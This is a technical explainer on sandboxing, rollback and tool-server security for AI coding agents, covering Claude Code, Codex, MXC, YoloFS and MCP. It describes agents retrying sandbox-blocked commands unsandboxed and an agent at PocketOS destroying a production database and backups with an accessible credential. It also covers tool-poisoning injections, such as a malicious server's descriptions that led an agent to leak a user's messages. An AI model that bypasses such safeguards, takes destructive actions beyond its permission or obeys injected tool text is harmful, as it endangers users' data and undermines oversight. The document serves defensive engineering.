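To open a file or contact a server, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel already blocks requests that the user's account does not permit, and a sandbox adds further restrictions. The kernel checks each request as it arrives, and every process that a command starts inherits the same limits. For `npm test`, the limits apply to the test runner and any package it loads.

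This also saves people work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's own use.

### How each mechanism limits a process

macOS includes a sandboxing framework called Seatbelt. The runtime writes a profile, a set of rules about which files a process may read or write and which connections it may open, and starts the command under it. The runtime can generate a different profile for the next command, so changing the policy is quick.

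On Linux, Claude Code and Codex confine commands with bubblewrap, which relies on namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a system resource, such as the filesystem or the network. In a confined command's version of the filesystem, the workspace is writable and almost everything else is read-only. An attempt to change a file in the home directory fails with the error "Read-only file system", even though the user could normally change that file.

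Landlock, another Linux feature, attaches access rules to a process without changing its view of the filesystem. A program can use it to restrict itself without administrator rights. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* explains that Codex also sets a flag that prevents the process from gaining privileges by launching programs that normally run with higher privileges. The process cannot unset the flag. OpenAI now keeps Landlock for machines where the bubblewrap sandbox cannot work fully.

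Containers use namespaces too, but they usually start from a prepared set of files instead of the developer's system. A process in a container can reach the developer's files only if someone shares them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which can access only a virtual disk and whatever the host shares with it. Faults in a kernel or sandbox sometimes let a process escape. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) proposes small virtual machines for higher-risk work, partly because language models are getting better at escaping.

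The stronger separation makes ordinary development less convenient because the agent needs the project's actual files and tools. It suits hosted agents better. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can use the network and any secrets it needs to install packages. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

### How a proxy enforces a list of hosts

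To limit a command to certain websites, the runtime needs a program that deals in host names. Claude Code runs a proxy outside the sandbox for this purpose. According to Anthropic, a connection works as follows:

1. The sandbox removes the direct route to the network. On Linux, the command gets a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
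2. Claude Code sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which many programs read to find a proxy.
3. The program gives the proxy the name of a host, such as `registry.npmjs.org`, and the proxy checks it against the allowed and denied domains.
4. If the name passes, the proxy looks up the address, connects to it and relays the traffic, normally without decrypting it.

Programs such as `curl` and `npm` use the proxy variables and connect normally. Programs that ignore them, as most database drivers do, cannot connect at all, so they cannot bypass the list.

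An early version of Codex's Windows sandbox lacked this protection. It set similar variables to send traffic to a dead address, but a program could still open its own connection. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer Wiesen calls the protection from these variables "advisory" for this reason, and notes that well-intentioned programs would get around it too.

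An allowed domain can also point to an unexpected address, because whoever controls the domain chooses the address. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused names that resolve only to local addresses, including the one cloud machines use to get information about themselves. Earlier versions connected to whatever address the name resolved to. A more ordinary problem is a broad entry such as `github.com`, which permits traffic to every account on GitHub, including an attacker's.

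File and network limits also protect each other. Anthropic points out that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the user's login keys. Without file limits, it could alter files that other programs use and gain network access through them.

### The state of native Windows

On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox still needs WSL2, while Codex has a native sandbox that took OpenAI considerable work to build.

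Wiesen considered three existing Windows features. AppContainer provides strong isolation, but it suits apps whose needs are known in advance. A coding agent may run almost any developer tool. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine that is separate from the user's files and tools, and it is not included in Windows Home. Using integrity levels would have meant marking the workspace as low-trust, allowing every low-trust process on the machine to write there.

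The Codex sandbox instead uses a security identifier (SID), which Windows uses to identify a user or group. During setup, Codex creates a SID that belongs to no real user, gives it write access to the workspace, and denies it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. It then starts each command with a write-restricted token. Windows lets such a process write only where both the user and at least one SID on the token's restricted list have write access. The list includes the new SID and the group Everyone, so commands can still write to folders where Everyone has write access.

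The network was harder to restrict. Windows Firewall cannot apply a rule to the invented SID, and a rule against `python.exe` would also stop the developer from using Python. OpenAI therefore created two local user accounts for running commands, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Creating the accounts and the rule requires administrator rights. Where company policy prevents this setup, OpenAI still offers the earlier design, whose network protection is weaker.

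Microsoft now has a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer lists the files and network destinations that a program may use, and MXC applies those limits through whichever isolation method is available. GitHub (2026) built Copilot's local sandbox on MXC for macOS, Linux and Windows. Microsoft made MXC generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026 (*Microsoft Execution Containers*).

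General availability means that Microsoft considers MXC ready for use, but it does not guarantee every configuration. Holmwood (2026) found in *MXC Internals* that the June preview came with a warning against treating any of its profiles as a security boundary. A team that wants to base a guarantee on MXC should check what Microsoft now promises for the isolation method it plans to use.

### What a path rule can express

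A path rule specifies which operations a process may perform at a location. OpenAI's permission profiles offer `read`, `write` and `deny`, and a rule for a narrower path overrides one for a broader path. A developer can therefore make a project writable but keep its `.devcontainer` folder read-only and block reads of its `.env` files, which often contain passwords.

Microsoft's announcement gives the example of an agent updating a website, which needs to change the site's repository and read the production server's configuration but should not modify that configuration. Such rules can express this exactly, with write access to the repository folder and read-only access to the configuration folder. The limit holds even if the agent decides that changing the server would be the quickest solution.

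No path rule can express "update the website without breaking it", because the kernel receives the same kind of request whether an edit fixes a page or empties it. In OpenAI's profiles, `write` also includes permission to create, rename and delete, so an agent that can correct a page can also delete it.

Pattern-based rules can also cover less than they appear to. On Linux and Windows, Codex applies a rule against reading any `.env` file by finding the matching files before the sandbox starts, and it may search only a set number of folders deep. Files that are deeper or created later could still be readable. An exact path is safer when the location is known.

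Writes inside the workspace can have effects elsewhere. A sandboxed command might change a build script that the developer later runs with full access from an ordinary terminal. To reduce this risk, Claude Code denies writes to certain files even inside the workspace, such as shell startup files, editor settings and git hooks, which are programs that git runs automatically. On Linux, if a command creates files that would make git treat the workspace as a repository's internal folder, Claude Code deletes some of them. It cannot protect every file that someone might run, because writing such files is much of a coding agent's job.

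### One configuration, five actions

Suppose a developer starts Claude Code on Linux in `~/code/shop` with the sandbox on. They have turned off retries outside the sandbox, exempted no commands from it, and hidden `~/.aws`, which holds cloud account keys. The strict list of allowed hosts contains only `registry.npmjs.org` and `api.github.com`. The environment includes a GitHub token that can change the project's repository.

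The agent runs `npm test`, and a malicious package loaded by the tests attempts five actions:

| Action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add a command to `~/.bashrc`, a shell startup file | Blocked | Bubblewrap makes the home directory read-only outside the workspace |
| Read the keys in `~/.aws` | Blocked | The developer's rule hides the folder |
| Upload source code to an unlisted host | Blocked | The proxy refuses the host, and there is no direct route |
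| Replace `src/billing.js` with an empty file | Allowed | The file is in the workspace |
| Delete a branch on GitHub | Allowed | The proxy permits the host, and GitHub accepts the token |

The default settings would change some of these results. Without the developer's rule, the package could read the keys. Without the strict list, the upload might wait for the user or the classifier to decide, and it would go through if the user had bypassed permissions. Under Codex's defaults, the package could probably read the keys too, but the upload and the branch deletion would fail because commands have no network access.

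Blocking the change to `src/billing.js` would require making the source code read-only, which would also stop the agent's own shell commands from changing it. The branch deletion and the loss of PocketOS's database both result from valid requests to a permitted service, and a token with fewer permissions would prevent them.

Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a real credential, and have the proxy insert the real one in requests to chosen hosts. This prevents the package from stealing the token for later use. But if GitHub is one of those hosts, the proxy would still put the real token into the deletion request, and GitHub would carry it out.

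A proxy can prevent this kind of misuse only if it can interpret the request. Anthropic uses such a proxy for git in the web version of Claude Code. It keeps the real GitHub credential outside the sandbox and checks, for example, that the agent pushes only to the configured branch. This is a much more useful restriction than just limiting the agent to contacting GitHub, but someone has to build an equivalent proxy for each service.

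### Checking for sandbox support at startup

A runtime must check that the machine supports these limits before relying on them. Claude Code checks at startup for the programs its sandbox needs. On Linux these include bubblewrap and `socat`, which relays traffic to the proxy. Codex uses the first copy of bubblewrap it finds on the user's search path, or tries its own helper if it finds none. Whichever program it uses becomes part of the trusted base.

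Bubblewrap may not work even when it is installed. Anthropic warns that Ubuntu 24.04 and later include AppArmor rules that stop it from creating user namespaces, which let an ordinary user set up a sandbox without administrator rights. Anthropic recommends an AppArmor profile that lifts the restriction for bubblewrap alone, whereas OpenAI suggests a setting that lifts it for every program. The profile takes slightly more work but changes less of the system's security.

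Running a sandbox inside a container can also fail, because bubblewrap may lack permission to set up its own view of running processes. For this case, Claude Code has a weaker mode that exposes information about other processes in the container. Anthropic recommends it only when the container already provides the isolation the user needs.

One way to test the sandbox is to attempt something it should prevent. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file called `sandbox-probe` in the home directory. If the sandbox is working and the home directory is not one of its writable folders, the command fails. Claude has to run the command for the test to be reliable, because commands that users type into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

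Support can also be partial. Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13, and later kernels have added to what it can control:

| Linux version | New control in Landlock |
|---|---|
| 5.13 | Reading, writing, creating and deleting files, and running programs |
| 5.19 | Moving or linking files between folders |
| 6.2 | Truncating files, which means cutting them short |
| 6.7 | TCP network connections, by port number |
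| 6.10 | Control requests to devices |
| 6.12 | Signals and some local sockets to processes outside the sandbox |

An older kernel can break builds or weaken protection, depending on which Landlock feature it lacks. Before Linux 5.19, Landlock always refused to move a file from one folder to another, so some builds would fail but no protection was lost. Before 6.2, it could not prevent truncation, so a process without write access to a file might still empty it. Even on a new kernel, a rule about port numbers cannot distinguish one website from another, so limiting commands to a list of hosts still requires a proxy.

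A runtime can check which Landlock version the kernel supports and apply only the available restrictions. The sandbox then works on more machines, but the protection it gives under the same setting depends on the kernel. A guarantee that relies on Landlock should therefore state a minimum kernel version, or the runtime should refuse to start on anything older.

MXC makes a similar choice on Windows. Holmwood found that the June preview had three methods of restricting file access. In order of preference, they were a Windows function that creates the whole sandbox, a system service that controls file access, and changes to the permissions on the user's own files. Standard builds left out the system service. MXC looked for that service's configuration tool in a fixed system folder instead of relying on an environment variable. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the environment could have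 made the tool seem missing and forced MXC to use a weaker method.

### When support is missing

By default, Claude Code fails open when its sandbox is unavailable. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it "runs commands without sandboxing". Earlier documentation described a warning before the unsandboxed commands, which the current passage doesn't mention. With `failIfUnavailable` on, Claude Code exits at startup instead.

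Commands may still be reviewed when the sandbox is missing. Claude Code can approve commands automatically because they are sandboxed, but unsandboxed commands go through the usual permission process. In Manual mode, a user might notice more prompts than usual. In auto mode, the classifier would review most of the commands, so the user might not notice that the sandbox is missing.

Codex is stricter when the operating system can't fully enforce a policy. On macOS, it refuses to run the command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the selected policy. On Linux, it refuses certain combinations of rules when it has to use an older method, Landlock. For example, a writable workspace with a read-only folder inside it is hard to express in Landlock because its rules only add permissions. Refusing the policy is safer than dropping the exception, which would leave the protected folder writable.

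A runtime that guarantees commands cannot write outside the workspace should fail closed, especially when nobody is watching, because the guarantee becomes false as soon as one command runs unsandboxed. Organisations that turn on `failIfUnavailable` for everyone have to plan for Claude Code not starting on their native Windows machines. Without such a guarantee, there is a reasonable case for failing open, since a developer whose computer lacks a required package can keep working, and someone who approves each command may not depend on the sandbox.

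### When the sandbox blocks a command

A sandbox can also start correctly and then block something the work requires. In Claude Code, the model may then retry the command with a parameter called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`, which asks to run it without any of the sandbox's limits. The permission mode determines who decides:

| Mode | Decision on an unsandboxed retry |
|---|---|
| Manual or `acceptEdits` | The user answers a prompt labelled "unsandboxed" |
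| Auto | The classifier reviews the command |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | The command runs without a prompt |

These are the defaults, and an existing allow rule for the command can approve the unsandboxed retry without a prompt. A user who wants to keep unsandboxed retries available can add a rule that always asks before one runs. That rule overrides the allow rule and applies even in `bypassPermissions` mode. Turning these retries off is simpler and supports a stronger guarantee.

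Retries are risky because a blocked operation can have an innocent or a harmful cause. A package manager may need its usual cache folder, or a malicious package may be trying to change the user's startup files. The model has to judge which it is, partly from the program's own output. If the retry goes ahead, the program gets access to much more than the file or host the sandbox blocked.

It is usually better to add the missing permission and keep the sandbox on. If `kubectl`, a tool for managing servers, needs to write to `~/.kube`, the developer can allow writes to that folder alone. If the developer has to exclude a tool such as Docker from the sandbox, the exclusion should not cover scripts in the workspace, because the agent could rewrite one and run it with the user's full access.

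The sandbox blocks individual operations but does not undo what the command has already done. A command that changes ten files and fails on the eleventh can leave the first ten changed, so a retry may start from a different state. The retry may also use a different temporary folder, because Claude Code sets `$TMPDIR` separately for sandboxed commands. That could cause trouble, as the `$HOME` deletions suggest. If the user's shell has no value for `$TMPDIR`, Claude Code supplies one for unsandboxed commands that use it, so the variable never expands to an empty string. Anthropic recommends using the working directory for temporary files that both sandboxed and unsandboxed commands need.

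## Making file changes reversible

A sandbox doesn't stop a bad write inside the workspace, such as the one that emptied `src/billing.js` in the earlier `npm test` example. The best protection for such a file is a way to restore its earlier contents.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring something exactly: a full record of its earlier state must exist, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write that state back, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. Git, checkpoints and backups all address the first condition, but they record different things, and some keep the record where the agent can delete it.

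| Method | Captures | Misses | Can the agent delete the history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | Committed files | Ignored files, uncommitted work, files outside the repository | Yes, if it can write to `.git` |
| Product checkpoints | Usually, files that built-in tools edit | Usually, changes made by shell commands; in some products, files outside the project | Often, if its shell is unsandboxed |
| Filesystem snapshots | Everything in a chosen area of the disk, whichever program changed it | Other areas, and changes since the last snapshot | Only if its account may delete snapshots |
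| Staged writes (YoloFS) | Every file change by a command run through it | Changes by programs outside it | No |
| Off-machine backups | Whatever the user selected | Changes since the last backup | Only with a credential that permits it |

### Git and backups

Most developers already use Git, and committing before a session gives them a known state to return to. But Zhong and colleagues point out that Git tracks only selected files inside one repository. Users often tell it to ignore large files and files that contain secrets, such as `.env`, so if an agent overwrites one of those, Git has no earlier version to restore.

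Git stores its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, so an agent can delete or overwrite it. Codex makes that folder read-only, which prevents this but also stops sandboxed commands from making commits.

Ordinary Git work can destroy history too. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a test task in which an agent must remove leaked passwords from a repository's history and recover teammates' work from deleted branches. That work survives only in commits that no branch points to. Removing the passwords completely requires purging such commits, so an agent that removes the passwords first permanently destroys the work it was meant to recover.

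A copy on another machine survives the loss of the disk. Pushing commits to a remote server copies tracked files, and a backup service can cover the rest. A nightly backup can still leave a day's work unprotected. Backups are also protected from the agent only if it cannot reach a credential that can delete them, as the agent at PocketOS did. A synchronised folder is a poor substitute because it usually copies deletions too.

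Some filesystems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take a snapshot of a whole area of the disk, including ignored files and changes made by shell commands. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for a Btrfs or LVM snapshot at 10 to 100 milliseconds, compared with up to 10 seconds for copying a folder. However, the user's files must already be on a filesystem that supports snapshots. Snapshots also mix the agent's changes with everyone else's, so rolling back the whole filesystem can discard unrelated work.

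### Checkpoints in current products

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at each user prompt, and its `/rewind` command can restore the code, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, these checkpoints cover only changes made with the file editing tools. The tilde deletion went through the shell, so rewinding would not have reversed it. Rewinding also doesn't restore most edits by subagents, or any file that is a symbolic or hard link. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

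Developers who build agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK have to turn checkpoints on. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.216, a rewind followed links when writing and deleting files, so undoing a change in the project could alter a file elsewhere.

Gemini CLI's checkpoints are also off by default. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that, once the user turns them on, Gemini CLI saves all the project's files before it runs a tool that modifies them. It saves the copies in a shadow repository, a Git repository separate from the project's own. Restoring a checkpoint reverts every project file, including any that a shell command has changed since. But Google's examples of tools that trigger a checkpoint all edit files, so a session that begins with a destructive shell command may have nothing to restore. Salesforce's *Checkpoints* says that Agentforce, the company's coding agent, takes a snapshot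 after every tool use, including commands, so there is a snapshot to restore if a later command is destructive.

VS Code shows pending edits that the user can keep or undo one at a time. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that changes made by terminal commands and scripts don't appear among these edits, so a user who reviews every listed edit may still miss some changes. Cursor's documentation from July 2025 says that checkpoints cover only the agent's changes, and tells users to rely on Git for permanent history.

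Checkpoints can be missing when someone needs them. Gemini CLI keeps its shadow repository in the home directory, so a command that deletes the home directory deletes the checkpoints too. The command-line version of Kiro, another coding agent, deletes its shadow repository when the session ends, so a user who notices the damage the next day can't restore files from it. Tabnine's checkpoints need Git, and if Git isn't installed, Tabnine silently fails to save any.

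Vendors also have reasons to leave checkpoints off. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that most users of its Hermes Agent never roll anything back, while the copies take up noticeable space. Anyone who plans to rely on checkpoints should first try restoring a file that the agent changed through the shell and one that Git ignores.

### How YoloFS works

YoloFS, the Linux filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, keeps an agent's changes away from the real files until the user accepts them. A hook in Claude Code, Copilot or Gemini CLI starts each of the agent's commands with YoloFS as its root filesystem, so the command and every program it starts can reach files only through YoloFS.

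Suppose a command empties `src/billing.js`, deletes `notes.md` and renames a large video file. YoloFS puts an empty version of `billing.js` in a separate store and marks `notes.md` as absent. For the video, it records that the new name refers to the original file, so it doesn't have to copy the contents. The agent's next command runs on the changed version of the project, but the user's real files are unchanged. YoloFS also writes each change to a journal.

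After every command, YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal, then gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If a later command changes a file already in the store, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot, an operation that Zhong and colleagues call travel. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can reverse a mistaken return and the user can find out what happened.

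When the agent finishes, the user reviews the overall changes and decides whether to commit them to the real files, discard them or leave them staged. The agent can't make this decision because YoloFS rejects commit requests from the agent's processes.

Staging can't reverse the reading of a secret, so YoloFS controls access by path as well. Each file or folder has one of five policies:

- `allow` permits reading, writing and running.
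- `read-only` permits reading and running.
- `deny` blocks all access.
- `ask` puts each access to the user.
- `write-ask` permits reading and running but asks before a write.

A file without its own rule follows the rule of the nearest folder above it that has one. By default, YoloFS asks the user before letting a command access the home directory. If a build script tries to read a login key there, YoloFS pauses the script and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. Deciding whether to allow that access is much easier than deciding whether a build command is safe. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access. The user can also turn an answer into a lasting rule that applies to that path for every command.

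The guarantee is that commands run through YoloFS cannot change the real files before the user commits. It depends on the Linux kernel and on about 10,700 lines of YoloFS code in its kernel module and command-line program. It also assumes that no outside service, such as Docker, changes files on a command's behalf. Zhong and colleagues describe the hook as handling commands, so a team should check that edits by the agent's built-in tools also go through YoloFS.

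YoloFS supports only the default Linux kernels of Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. It has little effect on speed. In a test based on real Linux kernel development, it was as fast as the ordinary ext4 filesystem, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code, with and without YoloFS, and three other agents on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In each task, a routine command, such as a code check or a build, also deleted or overwrote project files. In three tasks the cause was visible in a single script. In the others it was behind a Makefile, a longer chain of scripts or a compiled program. The agents were not told to look for destructive changes.

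In one of the 8 tasks where Claude undid the damage with YoloFS, a code checker deleted two files. Claude found the deletions in the list of changes, reasoned that "this seems unusual for a linting tool", and returned to the previous snapshot.

In the other three cases, Claude accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the task. A deployment script copied the source folder to a staging area and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. An installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and a tool for fixing settings overwrote two files.

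A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file inside or outside the project. Zhong and colleagues counted how often the user had to act before the agent could continue. Their test program approved every request and chose "don't ask again" wherever it could.

| Agent | Hidden damage reached the real files (of 11) | Agent asked the user (of 11) | Routine tasks completed | User interactions per routine task |
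|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 10 | 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 9 | 0 | 75% | 2.2 |

Gemini CLI failed to run the command in the two remaining damage tasks. Codex made its 11 requests after its sandbox blocked each command, asking to run the command outside the sandbox. Each request showed the command but not the hidden deletion, so a user could easily have approved it.

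YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without reducing its success rate, though Codex was interrupted just as rarely. The count excludes the final review because the agent doesn't have to wait for it. During that review, a real user would have to catch the three kinds of damage that Claude accepted. A user who commits the changes without reading them would need Git or a backup to recover the lost files.

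The 8 out of 11 result may also be optimistic. Zhong and colleagues deliberately used projects of 10 to 41 lines, which make an unexpected deletion easier to notice. A real build can change thousands of files. But they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, and later models may be better at noticing damage.

### Restoring the conversation and running programs

After a rollback, the agent's conversation may still describe files that no longer exist. AgentRewind, the system that Zhuang and colleagues built, restores the workspace and the conversation to the same point and adds a note about what went wrong. They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks with the model GPT-5.4:

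| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files restored, conversation kept | 65.9% |
| Conversation restored, files kept | 43.9% |
| Both restored, no note | 51.2% |

These figures measure whether the agent finished its work, not whether it avoided harm. They suggest that restoring the files while keeping the conversation can leave the agent confused. Claude Code offers this as an option, and the Agent SDK's rewind works this way. A short message telling the agent what has changed would probably help.

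In one task, an agent without rollback ran a program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote six deliberately faulty test files. The agent later made replacements that the software rejected in the same way, but their contents differed from the originals. With AgentRewind, an agent that made the same mistake recovered the original files and kept its earlier repairs.

Zhuang and colleagues are clear about what AgentRewind does not restore:

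- It skips `.env` files and other secrets, so changes to them remain.
- It deletes caches and build folders without saving them.
- It loses empty folders and most file permissions.
- It does not restore a `.git` folder at the top of the workspace. A rewind there returns the files to their earlier state but leaves the agent's commits in the history.
- It can't undo network requests or changes in programs running outside the workspace.

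Dong and colleagues explain that a running program may hold a file's contents in memory, so restoring only the files leaves it using contents that no longer match the disk. Restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have changed since its state was saved. Their system, DeltaBox, saves files and processes together while the agent waits for the model's next reply. It restores both in an average of 1.86 milliseconds, compared with 425 milliseconds for E2B, the fastest of the other sandboxes they tested. It is designed for agents that try many approaches to a problem and often backtrack. On an ordinary computer, a developer can avoid the worst mismatches by restarting development servers and other long-running programs after restoring files.

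DeltaBox can also save the state before a test run, keep the test results and then restore everything else. This would suit commands such as `npm test`, since the user needs the results of the tests but rarely the files they write. However, DeltaBox covers only the task's repository, so it does not restore files elsewhere in the sandbox.

Some systems roll back changes automatically. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, treats each command like a database transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. The sandbox copies the project, runs the command, and restores the copy if the command exits with an error. This works well for an installation that fails halfway, and all 20 of Yan's failed commands rolled back correctly. But if a command successfully deletes the wrong folder, it exits without an error, so the sandbox discards the copy and the loss is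 permanent. Copying a 250 MB project also increased the time for one installation by 39 percent, from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds.

### Losing someone's later work

Restoring an old version of a file can erase changes someone has made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a text file: an agent edited one paragraph, then a colleague edited another. Restoring the snapshot from before the agent's edit also erased the colleague's change in all four variants of the file. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

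They found similar problems in databases and Git. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check against that state would have passed. In Git, a command meant to undo the agent's latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and kept the agent's. When a merge was in progress, undoing a commit restored the files but lost Git's record of the unfinished merge.

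Some products can lose a user's edits by design. Kiro's *Never lose your way* warns that restoring a checkpoint reverts the whole of any file Kiro touched, including later edits by the user or another tool. Restoring in Gemini CLI reverts every file in the project. Committing in YoloFS could cause a similar loss, because it replaces the real file with the staged version, and the user may have edited the real file in the meantime.

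Restoring a file is safer if the runtime first checks whether the file has changed since the agent last edited it. If it hasn't, the runtime can restore the old version automatically. Otherwise, a person or a merge tool should combine the changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this check preserved later edits every time, but they did not test edits made during the restore.

### Five classes of reversibility

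Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how well someone could recover from them. The examples below are tools they tested.

| Class | What recovery is possible | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | None needed | Act | View staged changes in Git |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration | Act, then tell the user | Make a Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Create a database table |
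| R3, hard to recover | Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Unstage changes in Git |
| R4, irreversible | None | Never act without authorisation | Change data in a database |

An action's class depends on the circumstances. A database change is R4 by default, but a team can treat it as R1 if it saves the old values first and has a tested way to restore them. If the save fails, the action returns to R4. The classifier also treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. Saving a copy can't lower the class of an action that discloses information.

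Assigning the classes is harder than defining them. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI help, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. A tool's name can also mislead. Reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored a draft from a rich-text editor.

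The hints that tool servers provide, such as "read-only" or "destructive", also can't reliably determine the class. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes, the result differed from their draft label for 118 of 481 tools. For example, the hints can't express R2.

They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent sessions to see when a gate based on the classes would have asked for approval. They could identify the harmful action in 29 sessions where an attack succeeded. The gate would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that asked before every write would have done so before 18. In 1,209 harmless sessions, the gate would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895. But the gate flagged the 11 additional harmful actions only because it treated web requests as a possible way to leak data the agent had already read. The replay also doesn't show whether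 a user would have refused approval.

### Effects outside the local disk

Restoring a local snapshot can't make a disclosed secret private again. If a malicious package sends a login key to an attacker, the attacker still has the key after the workspace is restored. The owner can revoke the key to stop further use, but the attacker keeps any data already taken with it.

A deleted remote resource can be restored only if a copy exists, usually with the service that hosted it. A snapshot of a developer's laptop would not have contained PocketOS's production database. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that include connected databases as well as code, but a runtime on a laptop usually lacks the control over someone else's service needed to do this.

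Sometimes a second action can compensate for the first. In Yan's example, an agent starts a cloud server and then fails a later check. The runtime could send the provider a request to shut the server down, although the company would still pay for the time it ran. To do this in general, the runtime would need a procedure for reversing each kind of request it allows.

Rolling back can cause an agent to repeat an external action. If it sends an email and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, the restored conversation has no record of the email, and the agent may send it again. AgentRewind's note could prevent this, but only if the agent mentions the email in it. A log of external actions that survives every rollback would be more reliable.

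Safeguards against these effects have to be in place before the agent acts, so approval requests are more useful here than for ordinary edits. The agent can make ordinary edits freely if a tested copy of the files exists outside its reach.

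## Connecting tool servers that may be malicious

Coding agents often reach email, databases and cloud services through tool servers, so many actions that a snapshot can't reverse happen inside someone else's program. Most of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

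### How a tool server reaches the model

The runtime opens a separate connection to each server, asks for its list of tools and adds their definitions to the model's prompt. A definition gives the tool's name, description and accepted inputs, such as a `location` for a weather tool. The runtime then handles calls and results in the usual agent loop.

A local server is a program that the runtime starts on the user's machine with a command from a settings file, and it runs with the user's permissions. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that the runtime usually starts the server once and keeps it running for the whole session, so the same process receives the inputs of every call to that server. A malicious server that receives a private document in one call could send the document out during a later, unrelated call.

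A remote server runs on somebody else's computer. It cannot open the user's files by itself, but it receives anything the model puts into a call. Its operator can also change the code at any time, without the user installing anything.

Both kinds of server put text in the model's context. Tool descriptions usually arrive before the model calls any tool, and results arrive after each call. Either can contain a prompt injection. Security researchers use the term "tool poisoning" for injections hidden in a tool's description.

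### What the specification requires

A runtime can call tools without asking the user and still conform to the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. The specification states that "Tools represent arbitrary code execution" and that a runtime must get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. But this "must" is in lower case, and the specification treats such words as binding only when they are in capitals. The chapter on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a capitalised SHOULD to recommend that a person can always refuse a call. The specification also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

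Servers can attach annotations stating whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a server provides none, each defaults to its least safe value. The specification does use a capitalised MUST here, requiring runtimes to "consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers".

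In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers write that "Every property is a hint" in a tool's annotations, and that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. They tell anyone who needs a guarantee to use sandboxing or network controls.

The specification leaves each runtime to decide which servers count as trusted. According to the maintainers, most runtimes treat any installed server as trusted. Someone who installs a server just to try it may therefore cause the runtime to trust its annotations, and a runtime that skips approval for read-only tools will skip it for any tool the server annotates as read-only. Even annotations written in good faith are coarse, as Waghmare and Sufi found when they compared them with reversibility labels.

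### Three dangers and their limits

Harmful code in a local server can act as soon as the runtime starts it, before the model makes a choice or a person sees an approval request. The remedy is to isolate the server's process, which the user has to arrange separately because the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex do not cover tool servers. Anthropic's sandbox runtime can sandbox a single server. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends blocking a server's access to any sensitive files and internal networks it doesn't need.

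Isolating a tool server in a sandbox can guarantee that nothing the server process does will change files outside the folders the user listed, as long as the sandbox works and no outside service acts on the server's behalf. The guarantee also covers later versions of the server, whatever their code does. It doesn't apply to a remote server, because the user does not control the machine it runs on.

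Isolating a server does not stop its text from steering the model. The NSA describes a demonstration in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the agent into exposing the user's messages from the trusted server. A sandbox around the malicious server would not have blocked these descriptions, because the runtime needs them to offer the tools.

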